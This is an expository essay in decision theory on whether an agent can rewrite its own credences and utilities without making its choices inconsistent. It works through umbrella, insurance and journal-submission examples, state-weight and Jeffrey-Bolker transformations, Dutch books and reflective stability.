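# Whether an agent can change its own beliefs and values without making its other decisions inconsistent

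## Credences, utilities and what "inconsistent" can mean

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and values should combine in its choices. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Different combinations of belief and value can lead to the same choice. One walker might carry an umbrella because rain looks likely and getting soaked is unpleasant, while another carries one because she dreads getting soaked, even though she thinks rain is unlikely. An agent that could edit its own mind could therefore switch from the first outlook to the second and still carry the umbrella. But the switch might change its other choices, such as which bets it would take on the weather or how much it would pay for a better coat. The question is whether an agent can change its beliefs and values while keeping one choice the same, without making its other choices inconsistent.

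Standard decision theory rules out neither walker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how an agent's attitudes fit together and not with which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. Any fault in the exchange must therefore be a failure of fit, either within the new outlook or between the new outlook and the old one.

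### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem consists of options (what the agent can do), states (ways the world might be that the agent cannot control) and outcomes (what results from each option in each state). The agent has a credence P in each state, which is its degree of belief expressed as a probability. It assigns each outcome a utility U, a number for how much it values that outcome. The numbers in this table come from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

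| | Rain (P = 0.6) | No rain (P = 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (U = 5) | dry but encumbered (U = 5) | 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet (U = 0) | dry and free (U = 10) | 4 |

The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences:

EU(option) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the option in that state)

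Leaving the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it comes to 5, so an agent that goes by expected utility takes it. (The umbrella has no bearing on the weather. Where an option is itself evidence about the state, decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the sum.)

Most decision theorists now treat utility as a measure of preference rather than of pleasure or money, and the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy changes the numbers to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for a dry walk without it. The outcomes keep their ranking, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so the choice reverses. An agent can therefore keep the same ranking of outcomes and still choose differently.

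Suppose that the walker, starting from the numbers in the table, lowers its credence in rain to 0.2 and its utility for getting wet to −20. Leaving the umbrella still comes to 4, since 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 10 = 4, and taking it still comes to 5, so the walker makes the same choice by the same margin. The change does affect which of two free tickets it picks, if one is good for a coffee when it rains, the other is good for a coffee when it stays dry, and the walker likes coffee equally in all weathers. Before the change, it takes the rain ticket, because it puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of dry weather at 0.4. Afterwards, it takes the dry ticket, because it now puts the chance of dry weather at 0.8.

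### Rewriting is not learning

The walker's edit is a case of self-modification, which is a change an agent makes to its own credences, utilities or policy other than by learning from evidence. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation the agent might make, such as "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it".

Learning could have brought the walker to the same credence. Suppose a forecast of dry weather comes before 90 percent of dry days and 15 percent of rainy ones. Under conditionalization, the rule that new credences equal old credences conditional on what the agent has learned, a dry forecast takes the credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2. The utilities don't change, so leaving the umbrella now scores 8 and the walker leaves it. The choice has changed, but it would be odd to call that inconsistent, because before looking at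 the forecast the walker could have worked out what it would do on either result and would have endorsed both choices. The self-modifying walker reaches 0.2 with no forecast, then adjusts how much it minds getting wet so that the new credence doesn't change its choice about the umbrella.

Some similar cases fall outside the definition. Tastes can change without the agent changing them, as they do for many people who become parents. An agent can also limit its future options without changing its beliefs or desires. Ulysses, whose story the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses to introduce sequences of decisions, can sail past the sirens tied to the mast, which removes the option of staying on the island. If he could modify himself, he might instead make himself dislike singing.

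### From preferences back to credences and utilities

A representation theorem reverses the order of the umbrella example, which derived a choice from credences and utilities. It starts from an agent's preferences among options and shows that, if they satisfy certain conditions, there are credences and utilities relative to which the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The agent need not calculate expected utilities. In the words of Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory*, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximize expected utility.

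We can measure someone's utilities by offering them lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person prefers a vacation in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until they are indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. To compare their credences, we can offer them a prize on heads or the same prize on tails. If they would rather bet on heads, they presumably think heads is more likely, so long as the prize is worth the same to them however the coin lands.

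Leonard Savage, a statistician, proved in 1954 that preferences obeying a particular set of axioms yield both credences and utilities. The theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, even one that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

The meaning of the recovered numbers is open to dispute. The philosopher Brian Kim, in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, takes them to measure beliefs and desires that the agent really has, and contrasts this with a reading on which they only restate its preferences. Suppose an agent edits its credences and utilities but keeps every preference. On Kim's reading it has changed its mind, though its choices will never show it, while on the other reading it has changed nothing. The walker has changed on either reading, because its preference between the tickets has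 changed.

### Four meanings of "inconsistent"

The claim that the rewrite makes the walker's decisions inconsistent could mean any of four things, and the walker does better on some than on others.

They might mean that the choices the walker would make at a single moment do not fit together. An agent has coherence at a time when one pair of credences and utilities accounts for all the choices it would make at that time. The best-known failure comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. A safe option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. A gamble pays nothing on ticket 1 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. When tickets 35 to 100 pay $2,400 under both options, many people choose the safe one. When those tickets pay nothing under both options, many choose the gamble. Write p for the credence in ticket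 1 and q for the credence in tickets 2 to 34. The preference for the safe option requires

(p + q) × U($2,400) > p × U($0) + q × U($2,500)

and the preference for the gamble requires the reverse. No credences and utilities satisfy both, though either choice would be fine alone. One can rescue the pair by describing the outcomes more finely, so that winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as worse than simply winning nothing. The trouble is that the same move would excuse any violation of the theory whatever.

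The rewritten walker is coherent in this sense, provided all its choices now follow from the same pair of credences and utilities. A credence of 0.2 in rain and a utility of −20 for getting wet are as acceptable by this standard as any other values.

Kim argues that people cannot be required to be coherent across every possible decision problem, because they would need preferences over complete descriptions of the world, which no human being can grasp. Evidence also suggests that people construct their preferences for the occasion. In one experiment Kim describes, most students preferred a job at $36,500 with 5 vacation days to a job at $31,500 with 15. When students instead named the salary at which a job with 5 vacation days would be exactly as good as the $31,500 one, most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies the opposite preference.

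This is a serious objection to calling people irrational whenever their choices about lunch are inconsistent with their choices about vacations. It matters less for the question about self-modification, which arises only for an agent with fairly settled dispositions across many problems. An agent that formed new preferences for each decision would have no settled preferences for a rewrite to disturb. For agents somewhere in between, Kim's suggestion that rationality comes in degrees seems sensible, since one can ask how much a rewrite disturbs their dispositions and not just whether it does.

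A different complaint is that the walker's later choices depart from its earlier plans. Consistency over time requires an agent's later choices to agree with what it earlier planned or preferred for the situation it is now in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes someone who means to save for retirement but who, at each chance to save, prefers one more trivial indulgence. This person gives extra weight to immediate rewards, and so comes to prefer the small pleasure over the large one when the small one is near. Their preferences need not conflict at any single moment. The walker is in the same position if it planned at breakfast to take the rain ticket if offered, and then rewrote itself at noon. But a plan can specify different choices for different situations, so a walker that planned to take the rain ticket unless the forecast was dry, and that takes the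 dry ticket after a dry forecast, has kept to its plan.

The complaint may also be that the agent can be exploited. A Dutch book is a set of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose it money whatever happens. Suppose small sums of money are worth the same to the walker in any weather, and a slip pays $1 if it rains. The walker will pay up to 60 cents for the slip before the rewrite and will sell it for anything over 20 cents afterwards. A dealer who sells the walker the slip for 55 cents in the morning and buys it back for 25 cents in the afternoon makes 30 cents whether or not it rains.

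An agent whose preferences are incoherent at a single time can also face a sure loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C and C to A. Alex pays a dollar for each of three swaps and ends up with the original type of computer and $97 out of $100. So a sure loss alone does not show what is wrong with the agent. To guarantee the walker's loss, the dealer also has to know which way the walker's credence will move, and a walker that foresaw its own rewrite might well refuse the morning purchase.

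Finally, the agent might not approve of its own change, judging by its old credences and utilities. If the walker expects to be offered tickets this afternoon, it can predict that its rewritten self will take the dry one. By its present credences, that ticket gives a 0.4 chance of coffee and the other gives 0.6, so it will decline to rewrite itself unless something makes up for the difference. An agent has reflective stability if, given the chance to change itself or pick a successor, it would keep its own way of choosing. Approval is only loosely related to the other tests. A walker that expects no tickets and no dealers has no reason to object, and one that is paid enough for the rewrite could approve of it even if the dealer is waiting.

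An agent can therefore be coherent at every moment, before and after the rewrite, and still fail all the other tests, as the walker does once the tickets and the dealer are introduced. It remains to be settled which changes of credence and utility cause which of these failures, and whether anyone can state a requirement that rules out the harmful changes but not the harmless ones, and give an agent a good reason to follow it.

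## Changes that leave every choice as it was

The walker's rewrite changed which ticket it chose because the rewrite made only one outcome, getting wet, matter more. A coffee in the rain was worth the same as before, but the walker now thought rain was unlikely. A more thorough rewrite avoids this by lowering the walker's credence in rain from 0.6 to 0.2, as before, and also making everything that can happen in the rain count six times as much.

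| | Rain (P = 0.2) | No rain (P = 0.8) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | U = 30 | U = 5 | 10 |
| Leave it at home | U = 0 | U = 10 | 8 |

Both expected utilities have doubled. If a coffee used to add 1 unit of utility in any weather, it now adds 6 in the rain and 1 in the dry. The rain ticket's value therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the dry ticket's from 0.4 to 0.8, so the walker still takes the rain ticket. Money also counts six times as much in the rain, so the slip that pays $1 if it rains is still worth 60 cents to the walker, who won't sell it to the dealer for 25.

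An equivalence transformation changes an agent's credences and utilities together without changing what it would choose in any decision it could face. Decision theorists have worked out two main families of these transformations, one for Savage's theory and one for a rival theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey.

### State weights

The new walker has state-dependent utility, which means that the same outcome can have a different utility in different states. Being dry but encumbered is worth 30 to it in the rain and 5 otherwise. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gives the general recipe. Choose a positive number f(s), a weight, for each state s. Multiply the credence in each state by its weight, rescale so that the credences again add up to 1, and divide every utility in that state by the same weight:

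P′(s) = P(s) f(s) / F, where F = Σ P(t) f(t), summed over all states t

U′(x, s) = U(x) / f(s)

For any act A, which in Savage's theory is an assignment of an outcome A(s) to every state, the weights cancel:

EU′(A) = Σ P′(s) U′(A(s), s) = (1/F) Σ P(s) U(A(s)) = EU(A) / F

The change divides every act's expected utility by the same positive number, F, so it doesn't affect how any two acts compare. The walker's weights were 1/6 for rain and 1 for dry weather, so F is 0.5.

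The original and rewritten agents still agree after learning something new. If both conditionalize on E, a set of states, the rewritten agent's expected utility for any act is the original agent's divided by the average weight of the states in E, and that average is again the same for every act. After the dry forecast in the last section, the original walker scored taking the umbrella at 5 and leaving it at 8. The same forecast lowers the rewritten walker's probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.04. Taking the umbrella then scores 0.04 × 30 + 0.96 × 5 = 6, and leaving it scores 9.6. Both scores are 1.2 times the original walker's, so both walkers leave the umbrella at home.

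The weights have to be positive. A negative weight would produce a negative credence. A weight of zero on rain would make the walker certain that it will not rain, and no finite utility could compensate, because zero times any finite number is zero. The walker would then be indifferent between a free rain ticket and no ticket, though it used to prefer the ticket. It can lower its credence in rain to one in a billion if it scales up the utilities to match, but it can't lower it to zero.

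Movement in the other direction is possible, as Baccelli (2021) shows in *Expected Utility in 3D*. An agent with zero credence in a state can adopt a positive credence in it, so long as it also gives every outcome in that state the same utility. Not caring what happens in a state and thinking the state impossible lead to the same bets. (They come apart if the agent then learns that the state is actual. An agent that gave it some credence will be indifferent among all its options, whereas conditionalization gives no instructions to an agent that had ruled the state out.)

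An agent can move from any credences P to any others P′ that are positive in the same states by setting each weight to P′(s)/P(s). Baccelli points out that we could therefore describe all agents who satisfy Savage's axioms as sharing one set of credences, say equal credence in every state, however differently they behave. An agent could adopt almost any beliefs and still make the same choices, provided it accepted some odd-looking utilities. Its values would change much less than its beliefs, because outcomes within each state keep their order and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and only the scale varies from state to state. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify an agent's desires but leave its beliefs essentially unidentified.

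The recipe assumes that the agent's options don't affect which state comes about. Suppose instead that someone thinks exercise would cut their chance of illness from 1/2 to 1/4. Being well has a utility of 10, being ill has a utility of 2, and exercise lowers utility by 1 either way. The expected utility of exercising is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 9 = 7, against 6 for not exercising. Now apply a weight of 1/4 to illness and 1 to health. The credence in illness falls to 1/13 with exercise and 1/5 without it, and every utility that goes with illness is multiplied by four. The expected utility is now about 8.6 for exercising and 9.6 for not exercising. The choice reverses because the change divides each option's expected utility by its average weight F, which is 13/16 for exercising and 5/8 for not exercising.

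Karni describes a practical version of this problem, in which an insurer attributes the wrong credences and utilities to a client but still gets all the client's present preferences right. If the client's behaviour affects the risk, the insurer may then be wrong about what the client will prefer once new information arrives.

An agent could repair the exercise case by adjusting its utilities separately for each option. Baccelli shows that, with such adjustments, an agent's credences in the same states can vary with the option it is considering while all its preferences match those of an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. Suppose an act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states with credences 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and utility equals the payoff. The agent then values the act the same as a certain 25. It also does so if utility is the square root of the payoff and the credences are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35.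 A different act could have a different pair of utilities and credences. This has a natural interpretation, strange as it sounds, in which the agent works to improve its odds and the work lowers its utility.

### Why Savage's credences are usually called unique

The usual textbook claim that Savage's theorem recovers exactly one set of credences from an agent's preferences is correct if utility is not allowed to depend on the state. If the agent prefers outcome x to outcome y, the utility gap between them in state s after the change is (U(x) − U(y)) / f(s). For this gap to be the same in every state, f(s) must also be the same in every state, and rescaling then returns the credences to their original values.

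Nothing in the agent's choices supports the restriction. Savage's axioms exclude an agent that ranks outcomes differently in different states, such as one that prefers soup to ice cream in the cold and ice cream to soup in the heat. But they can't exclude a walker who has credence 0.2 in rain and for whom everything counts six times as much in the rain, since this walker makes the same choices as one who has credence 0.6 and whose utilities ignore the weather. Betting odds can't distinguish the two, because both will pay 60 cents for the slip. Karni therefore calls the restriction a convention that has no meaning in terms of choice and can't be refuted by it. Baccelli credits Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane with making the point most forcefully. They write that state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

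A richer record of choices might reveal more. Karni considers agents who choose whole plans, each specifying what to do and what to bet on for every observation they might make. Someone might plan a diet and an insurance policy for each possible result of a cholesterol test. If preferences among these plans satisfy certain further axioms, they reveal which bets exactly compensate for the direct effect of, say, falling ill. This determines how utility compares across states, which makes the credences unique. Baccelli doubts that an agent's influence over events will always reveal its beliefs, because some agents that think they have such influence choose exactly as if they had none. The two positions are compatible, since Karni's axioms describe agents whose choices carry the extra information, and a given agent may not be one of them.

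In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler allow utility to depend on events, accept that many sets of credences will then fit an agent's choices, and offer an economic reason for singling one out. That reason might settle which credences and utilities an economist should use to describe the agent, but it wouldn't stop the agent from changing to another pair that fits the same choices.

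### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

Jeffrey's theory does without the division into acts, states and outcomes. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets it out for economists. The agent has attitudes to propositions, such as "I go for a swim with friends" or "I get cramp". Each proposition X has a credence P(X) and a desirability V(X), which is the agent's expected utility given that X is true. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is the average of theirs, weighted by their credences:

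V(X or Y) = (P(X) V(X) + P(Y) V(Y)) / (P(X) + P(Y))

One attraction is that the agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what. Unlike an agent in Savage's theory, it never has to rank impossible gambles, such as one in which a coin toss decides tomorrow's weather.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved which pairs of credences and desirabilities give the same ranking of propositions. Starting from P and V, the others are exactly those of the form

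P′(X) = P(X) (cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

where the constants a, b, c and d meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0
- cV(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is bound to be true
- cV(X) + d > 0 for every proposition X except the contradiction

The second condition gives T a credence of 1 and the third keeps all the credences positive. With the first, they guarantee that the ranking survives, as we can see by subtracting one new desirability from another:

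V′(X) − V′(Y) = (ad − bc) (V(X) − V(Y)) / [(cV(X) + d) (cV(Y) + d)]

Every factor on the right except V(X) − V(Y) is positive, so the new difference has the same sign as the old one. The signs still match after the agent learns E, because when the agent conditionalizes on E, the desirability of X becomes that of "X and E", and the transformation preserves the order of all such conjunctions.

It remains to check that the new numbers really are credences and desirabilities. For this it helps to multiply the two together. Let Q(X) = P(X) V(X). When X and Y exclude each other, Q(X or Y) = Q(X) + Q(Y), just as with credences, and desirability is the ratio Q/P. In these terms the transformation is simply

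P′ = cQ + dP

Q′ = aQ + bP

Sums of this kind are still additive over incompatible propositions, so P′ obeys the rules for credences and V′ = Q′/P′ is still a weighted average. If desirabilities have a lower bound, we can also add a constant to make them all positive and rescale them so that Q(T) = 1. Q then obeys the rules of probability too, so two probability measures, P and Q, can represent an agent's preferences.

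Each proposition X can also be drawn as an arrow from the origin that goes P(X) to the right and Q(X) up, or down if Q(X) is negative. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability, and when X and Y exclude each other, the arrow for "X or Y" is the sum of their arrows. The transformation stretches, shears or rotates the whole picture. The slopes keep their order as long as the transformation doesn't produce a mirror image (the first condition) and every arrow still points to the right of the vertical (the third).

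*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2019) has an example that shows how this transformation changes an agent's beliefs and values. Eve has sent a paper to a journal, which will accept it, ask for a revision or reject it. Suppose that her attitudes are those in the first two rows below, and that we apply the transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1.

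| | Accepted | Revision | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old credence | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Old utility | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| New credence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New utility | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Eve has become more hopeful, but acceptance would please her less and rejection would hurt more. She still ranks possible news in the same order. If she hears only that the journal will not ask for a revision, the news scores (0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.75 = 0 on her old attitudes and (0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2) / 0.75 = 0 on her new ones. Samet and Schmeidler prove that all the pairs of credences and utilities that fit such a ranking lie along a single line ordered by optimism. As the credences become more optimistic, the utilities become less "content": gains near the top count for less relative to gains near the bottom.

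So Eve has much less freedom than an agent using state weights. She can become more hopeful or more gloomy, but her credence in a revision stays at 0.25 because a revision is exactly as good as she expects things to be overall. She also can't change the ratio of her credences in two equally desirable propositions, because the transformation multiplies both credences by the same factor.

If V takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values, the agent cannot change its probabilities without changing some of its choices. If c were positive, cV(X) + d would be negative when V(X) is low enough, and if c were negative, it would be negative when V(X) is high enough. The third condition therefore requires c = 0. The second then gives d = 1, so P′ = P, and the agent can change only the zero point and unit of its desirabilities. In the drawing, some arrows point arbitrarily close to straight up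 and others arbitrarily close to straight down, which leaves no room to tilt them.

It is hard to say what kind of agent this would be. Broome notes that desirabilities unbounded in only one direction can be made bounded by a suitable transformation, so having unbounded desirabilities need not mean caring enormously about anything. Jeffrey gives the only general test for preferences unbounded in both directions, and Broome finds it "intuitively opaque".

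The denominators in this construction behave like probabilities in some respects, though any list of numbers can be written as a list of fractions, and calling the denominators "probabilities" doesn't make them so. Broome describes a test that starts with two propositions the agent likes equally and combines each with a third, incompatible with both, that it likes more or less than them. The agent will be indifferent between the two combinations only if the first two propositions are equally probable. One of Bolker's axioms requires the test to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use, and many rankings would violate that axiom. But the ranking alone does not determine which of two unequally desirable propositions is more probable, as Eve's two rows of credences show for acceptance and rejection.

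### Which comparisons count as choices

In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition's desirability is how welcome it would be as news, but the act that would be the best news is not always the one you should choose. Broome illustrates this with a game between you and a twin who thinks like you. Each of you can be nice or nasty. You get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that your twin will do whatever you do. Being nice then has a desirability of 4.5 and being nasty 1.6, so learning that you will be nice would be good news. But your choice has no influence on your twin, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the higher desirability, which is being nice. Under causal decision theory, you should consider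 only what your act would cause, not what it would indicate, and so be nasty. Broome sides with the causal theory about decisions and defends Jeffrey's theory as an account of value.

The disagreement affects which rewrites are harmless. Suppose an agent can choose act A or act B, and its choice doesn't influence which of two worlds it is in. Before deciding, it gives each of the four combinations of act and world a credence of 1/4. A has a utility of 1 in world 1 and −0.8 in world 2, while B has a utility of −0.1 in both. The expected utility is 0.1 for A and −0.1 for B, so both theories recommend A. The agent then applies the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.9 and d = 1.

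| | Old credence | Old utility | New credence | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in world 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.53 |
| A in world 2 | 0.25 | −0.8 | 0.07 | −2.86 |
| B in world 1 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2275 | −0.11 |
| B in world 2 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.2275 | −0.11 |

An evidential agent evaluates A using its credences given A, which are 0.475/0.545 ≈ 0.87 for world 1 and 0.13 for world 2. A's expected utility is then about 0.09 and B's is −0.11, so the agent still chooses A. A causal agent uses its overall credences in the two worlds, now 0.7025 and 0.2975, whichever act it is considering. For this agent, A's expected utility is 0.7025 × 0.53 − 0.2975 × 2.86, or about −0.48, and B's is −0.11, so it now chooses B.

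Before the change, the agent's act was no evidence about which world it was in. Afterwards, choosing A is strong evidence of being in world 1. The evidential agent counts this evidence in A's favour, which offsets A's much lower utility in world 2. The causal agent ignores the evidence but still counts the lower utility, so the change is not an equivalence transformation for that agent.

State weights would have been safe for it, since the choice between A and B doesn't affect the worlds. But they change preferences about news. The original walker, if dry but encumbered, didn't mind whether it was raining. The walker with weighted utilities would much rather learn that it is dry but encumbered in the rain, worth 30, than dry but encumbered without rain, worth 5. No act in Savage's theory tests this preference, because an act determines what happens in each state, not which state is actual.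 Whether this counts against the equivalence depends on whether a preference about news is a choice. Samet and Schmeidler say it isn't. They regard desirability as a different kind of data, which people reveal in what they report about their lives and which brain measurements might in principle detect.

An agent that has to preserve both its choices among acts and its preferences about news is no longer free to change its beliefs and values. Samet and Schmeidler start with Eve's situation, in which the act is fixed, and then let the act vary. They show that if the rankings of news under many different acts satisfy some consistency axioms, only one pair of credences and utilities fits them all (apart from the zero point and unit of utility). If an act gives two states the same outcome, the transformation must multiply their credences by the same factor. With enough acts available, any two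 states share an outcome under one of them, so the factor must be the same for every state. Since credences add up to 1, that factor must be 1.

### Different minds or different descriptions

The original walker and the rewritten one may be two minds, or one mind with two descriptions. Which they are depends on the dispute from the last section about whether credences are real or only restate preferences. Edward Elliott calls the two sides realists and constructivists in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Realists also hold that credences help to cause preferences. But a realist can accept that different numbers sometimes describe the same mind, just as metres and inches can describe the same length.

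The philosopher Lyle Zynda drew attention to this problem in 2000 with an example that Elliott builds on. It replaces every credence p with 9p + 1, so that certainty becomes 10 and impossibility becomes 1. The new numbers are not probabilities, but the agent makes all the same choices if it subtracts the right amount when calculating an act's value. Zynda suggested that if we treat such representations as equivalent, only what they all have in common can be real, and he took this to be the order in which an agent ranks propositions by confidence. State weights make that position hard to hold because they can change even the order. The walker, for example, used to think rain more likely than not and now thinks it less likely than not.

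Elliott rejects the idea that only features common to every representation are real. Lengths add if we measure them in metres and multiply if we use a suitable exponential scale, but this doesn't make the addition of lengths an illusion. Elliott's test is whether two representations have the same structure. In expected utility theory, any credences can go with any utilities. Two versions of the theory describe the same minds, in the simplest cases, if we can convert one into the other by relabelling the credence scale and, separately, the utility scale. Zynda's example passes because every credence of 0.5 becomes 5.5, whatever it is a credence in.

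State weights fail this test. Being dry but encumbered had a utility of 5 in any weather, and it now has a utility of 30 in the rain and 5 otherwise. No relabelling can turn 5 into both 30 and 5. Elliott concludes that the two representations describe different psychologies that happen to produce the same preferences. The same reasoning seems to apply to the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation, which turned four equal credences of 1/4 into three different numbers. The argument rests on a judgement about which correspondences are natural. Elliott grants that artificial ways of matching the two theories might exist but dismisses them as formal curiosities. This will not persuade constructivists, who think there is nothing to match except the preferences.

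The realist has a reason to care about the difference even though no present choice reveals it. Suppose both walkers later come to value each outcome the same whatever the weather, and their credences stay as they are. The original walker, whose credence in rain is 0.6, still takes the rain ticket. The rewritten walker, whose credence is 0.2, switches to the dry ticket. Any later change to the utilities alone, or to the credences alone by something other than evidence, can make two agents choose differently even if all their earlier choices agreed. A constructivist would have to say that a change to the utilities that leaves the credences alone was never well defined.

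## Changes that keep only the present choice

An agent that cares about just one decision needs only a much smaller rewrite of its beliefs and values. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to insure its house for the year. Its credence in a flood is 0.2, and it would lose 100 units of utility if a flood hit the house uninsured. Buying a policy that covers all the damage would lower its utility by 15. Without the policy, its expected loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 15, so the agent insures.

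Write L for the cost of an uninsured flood. The agent insures whenever

P(flood) × L > 15

This is one inequality with two unknowns, and for any credence above zero, the agent can find a loss large enough to satisfy it. At a credence of 0.9, any loss above about 17 is enough, and at a credence of 0.001, any loss above 15,000. If the agent also wants to keep the margin of 5 by which insuring is better, it has to keep P(flood) × L at 20, which still leaves one loss for every positive credence.

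*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, an online post, describes two billionaires who move their donations from malaria prevention to research on AI alignment. April used to think the research had a 0.001 percent chance of working and now thinks it has a 10 percent chance. She values success as much as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 percent, but new moral arguments about the long-term future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both calculate an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they make the same donation. But April would bet on the research succeeding at odds that Autumn would refuse, and Autumn would be keener on other projects that protect distant generations.

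Suppose the agent with the house lowers its credence in a flood to 0.05 and raises the loss it assigns to an uninsured flood to 400. The product is still 20, so it still prefers insurance by the same margin. Then it is offered a bet that wins 10 units if there is a flood and loses 1 unit otherwise. Before the change, the agent would have taken the bet, which was worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Now it declines, because the bet is worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45. The agent used to take flood bets that paid more than 4 times the stake and now takes only those that pay more than 19 times the stake, so its decisions change only for the bets in between.

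The agent could restore its original choice on this bet by raising the utility of winning from 10 to 43, but a bet for a different prize would need a separate change. To restore its choices on all bets at once, it has to multiply the utility of every outcome with a flood by 0.2/0.05 = 4, and of every outcome without one by 0.8/0.95 ≈ 0.84. (Only the ratio matters, so 4.75 and 1 would also work.) This is the change by state weights from the last section.

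| | Before | Only the flood loss changes | Everything changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in a flood | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Uninsured flood | −100 | −400 | −400 |
| Price of the policy | −15 | −15 | −60 in a flood, −12.6 otherwise |
| Gain from insuring | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Value of the bet | 1.2 | −0.45 | 1.2 |

### Complete changes and local ones

A local change has to preserve just the agent's present choice. If the agent might face any decision at all, only a complete change preserves all its choices.

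Put this way, the dilemma is true by definition, because an equivalence transformation is a change that alters no choice. It matters because so few changes qualify. Assume that the agent maximizes expected utility before and after the change, that its options include every assignment of outcomes to states, and that nothing it does affects whether there is a flood. Once it has picked its new credences, its only remaining freedom is to multiply all its utilities by a common factor and to add a constant to every utility in a given state. The scale of its utilities in one state relative to another has to change to match the new credences.

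An agent with fewer decisions ahead of it has more room to change its beliefs and values. If the only other decision it will ever face is a flood bet at 25 to 1, it can lower its credence in a flood to 0.05 without ill effect, because it takes that bet either way. But it would need to foresee its options rather well. Suppose the insurer adds a cheaper policy, costing 8, that covers half the damage. Before the change, the agent would put the expected cost of half cover at 8 + 0.2 × 50 = 18, so it would still prefer full cover at 15. Now suppose the agent lowered its credence to 0.05 and raised the cost of an uninsured flood to 400, but left the cost of a half-covered one at 50. It would still prefer full cover to none, but it would put half cover at 8 + 0.05 × 50 = 10.5 and choose that instead.

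After a local change, new evidence can also lead the agent to choose differently than it would have before. Suppose the agent hears a warning that is twice as likely before a flood as otherwise. Its old credence would have risen from 0.2 to 1/3, making insurance worth about 33 to it. Its new credence rises from 0.05 to about 0.095, making insurance worth 0.095 × 400, or about 38. If the insurer responds to the warning by charging 35, the rewritten agent buys insurance that the old agent would have declined.

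A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes a more striking failure. A founder has a 10 percent chance of making $9 billion but would feel better believing in a 90 percent chance of $1 billion. Both have an expected value of $0.9 billion. The founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. The true chance rises to 18 percent, which makes the venture worth about $1.64 billion, but the founder's preferred credence rises only from 90 to 95 percent. To reach the correct value with a $1 billion prize, the founder would need a credence of 164 percent. This happens because the founder rescaled only the prize. A credence of 95 percent would lead to the right decision if the founder also rescaled the value of whatever they gave up to start the company, dividing it by nine in the case where the company succeeds and multiplying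 it by nine in the case where it fails.

The assumption that the agent can't affect the flood also matters. If the agent can affect it by clearing its drains, even rescaling by state weights may reverse a choice, as it did for the person deciding whether to exercise.

### Using different outlooks for different decisions

The rewritten agent is still coherent when it turns down the flood bet, as the walker was when taking the dry ticket, because its new credence and utilities account for everything it now does. It disagrees with its former self, but whether that is a fault depends on which rules, if any, govern changes of mind.

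The agent would have more trouble if it also tried to keep its old choices, for instance by using the new outlook for insurance and the old one for everything else. If it applies the new outlook only to the original choice of whether to insure, no conflict arises, because the old outlook also recommends insuring and so accounts for all the agent's choices. But then the new outlook doesn't change what the agent does. If the agent applies the new outlook to a decision on which the two outlooks disagree, its choices can conflict.

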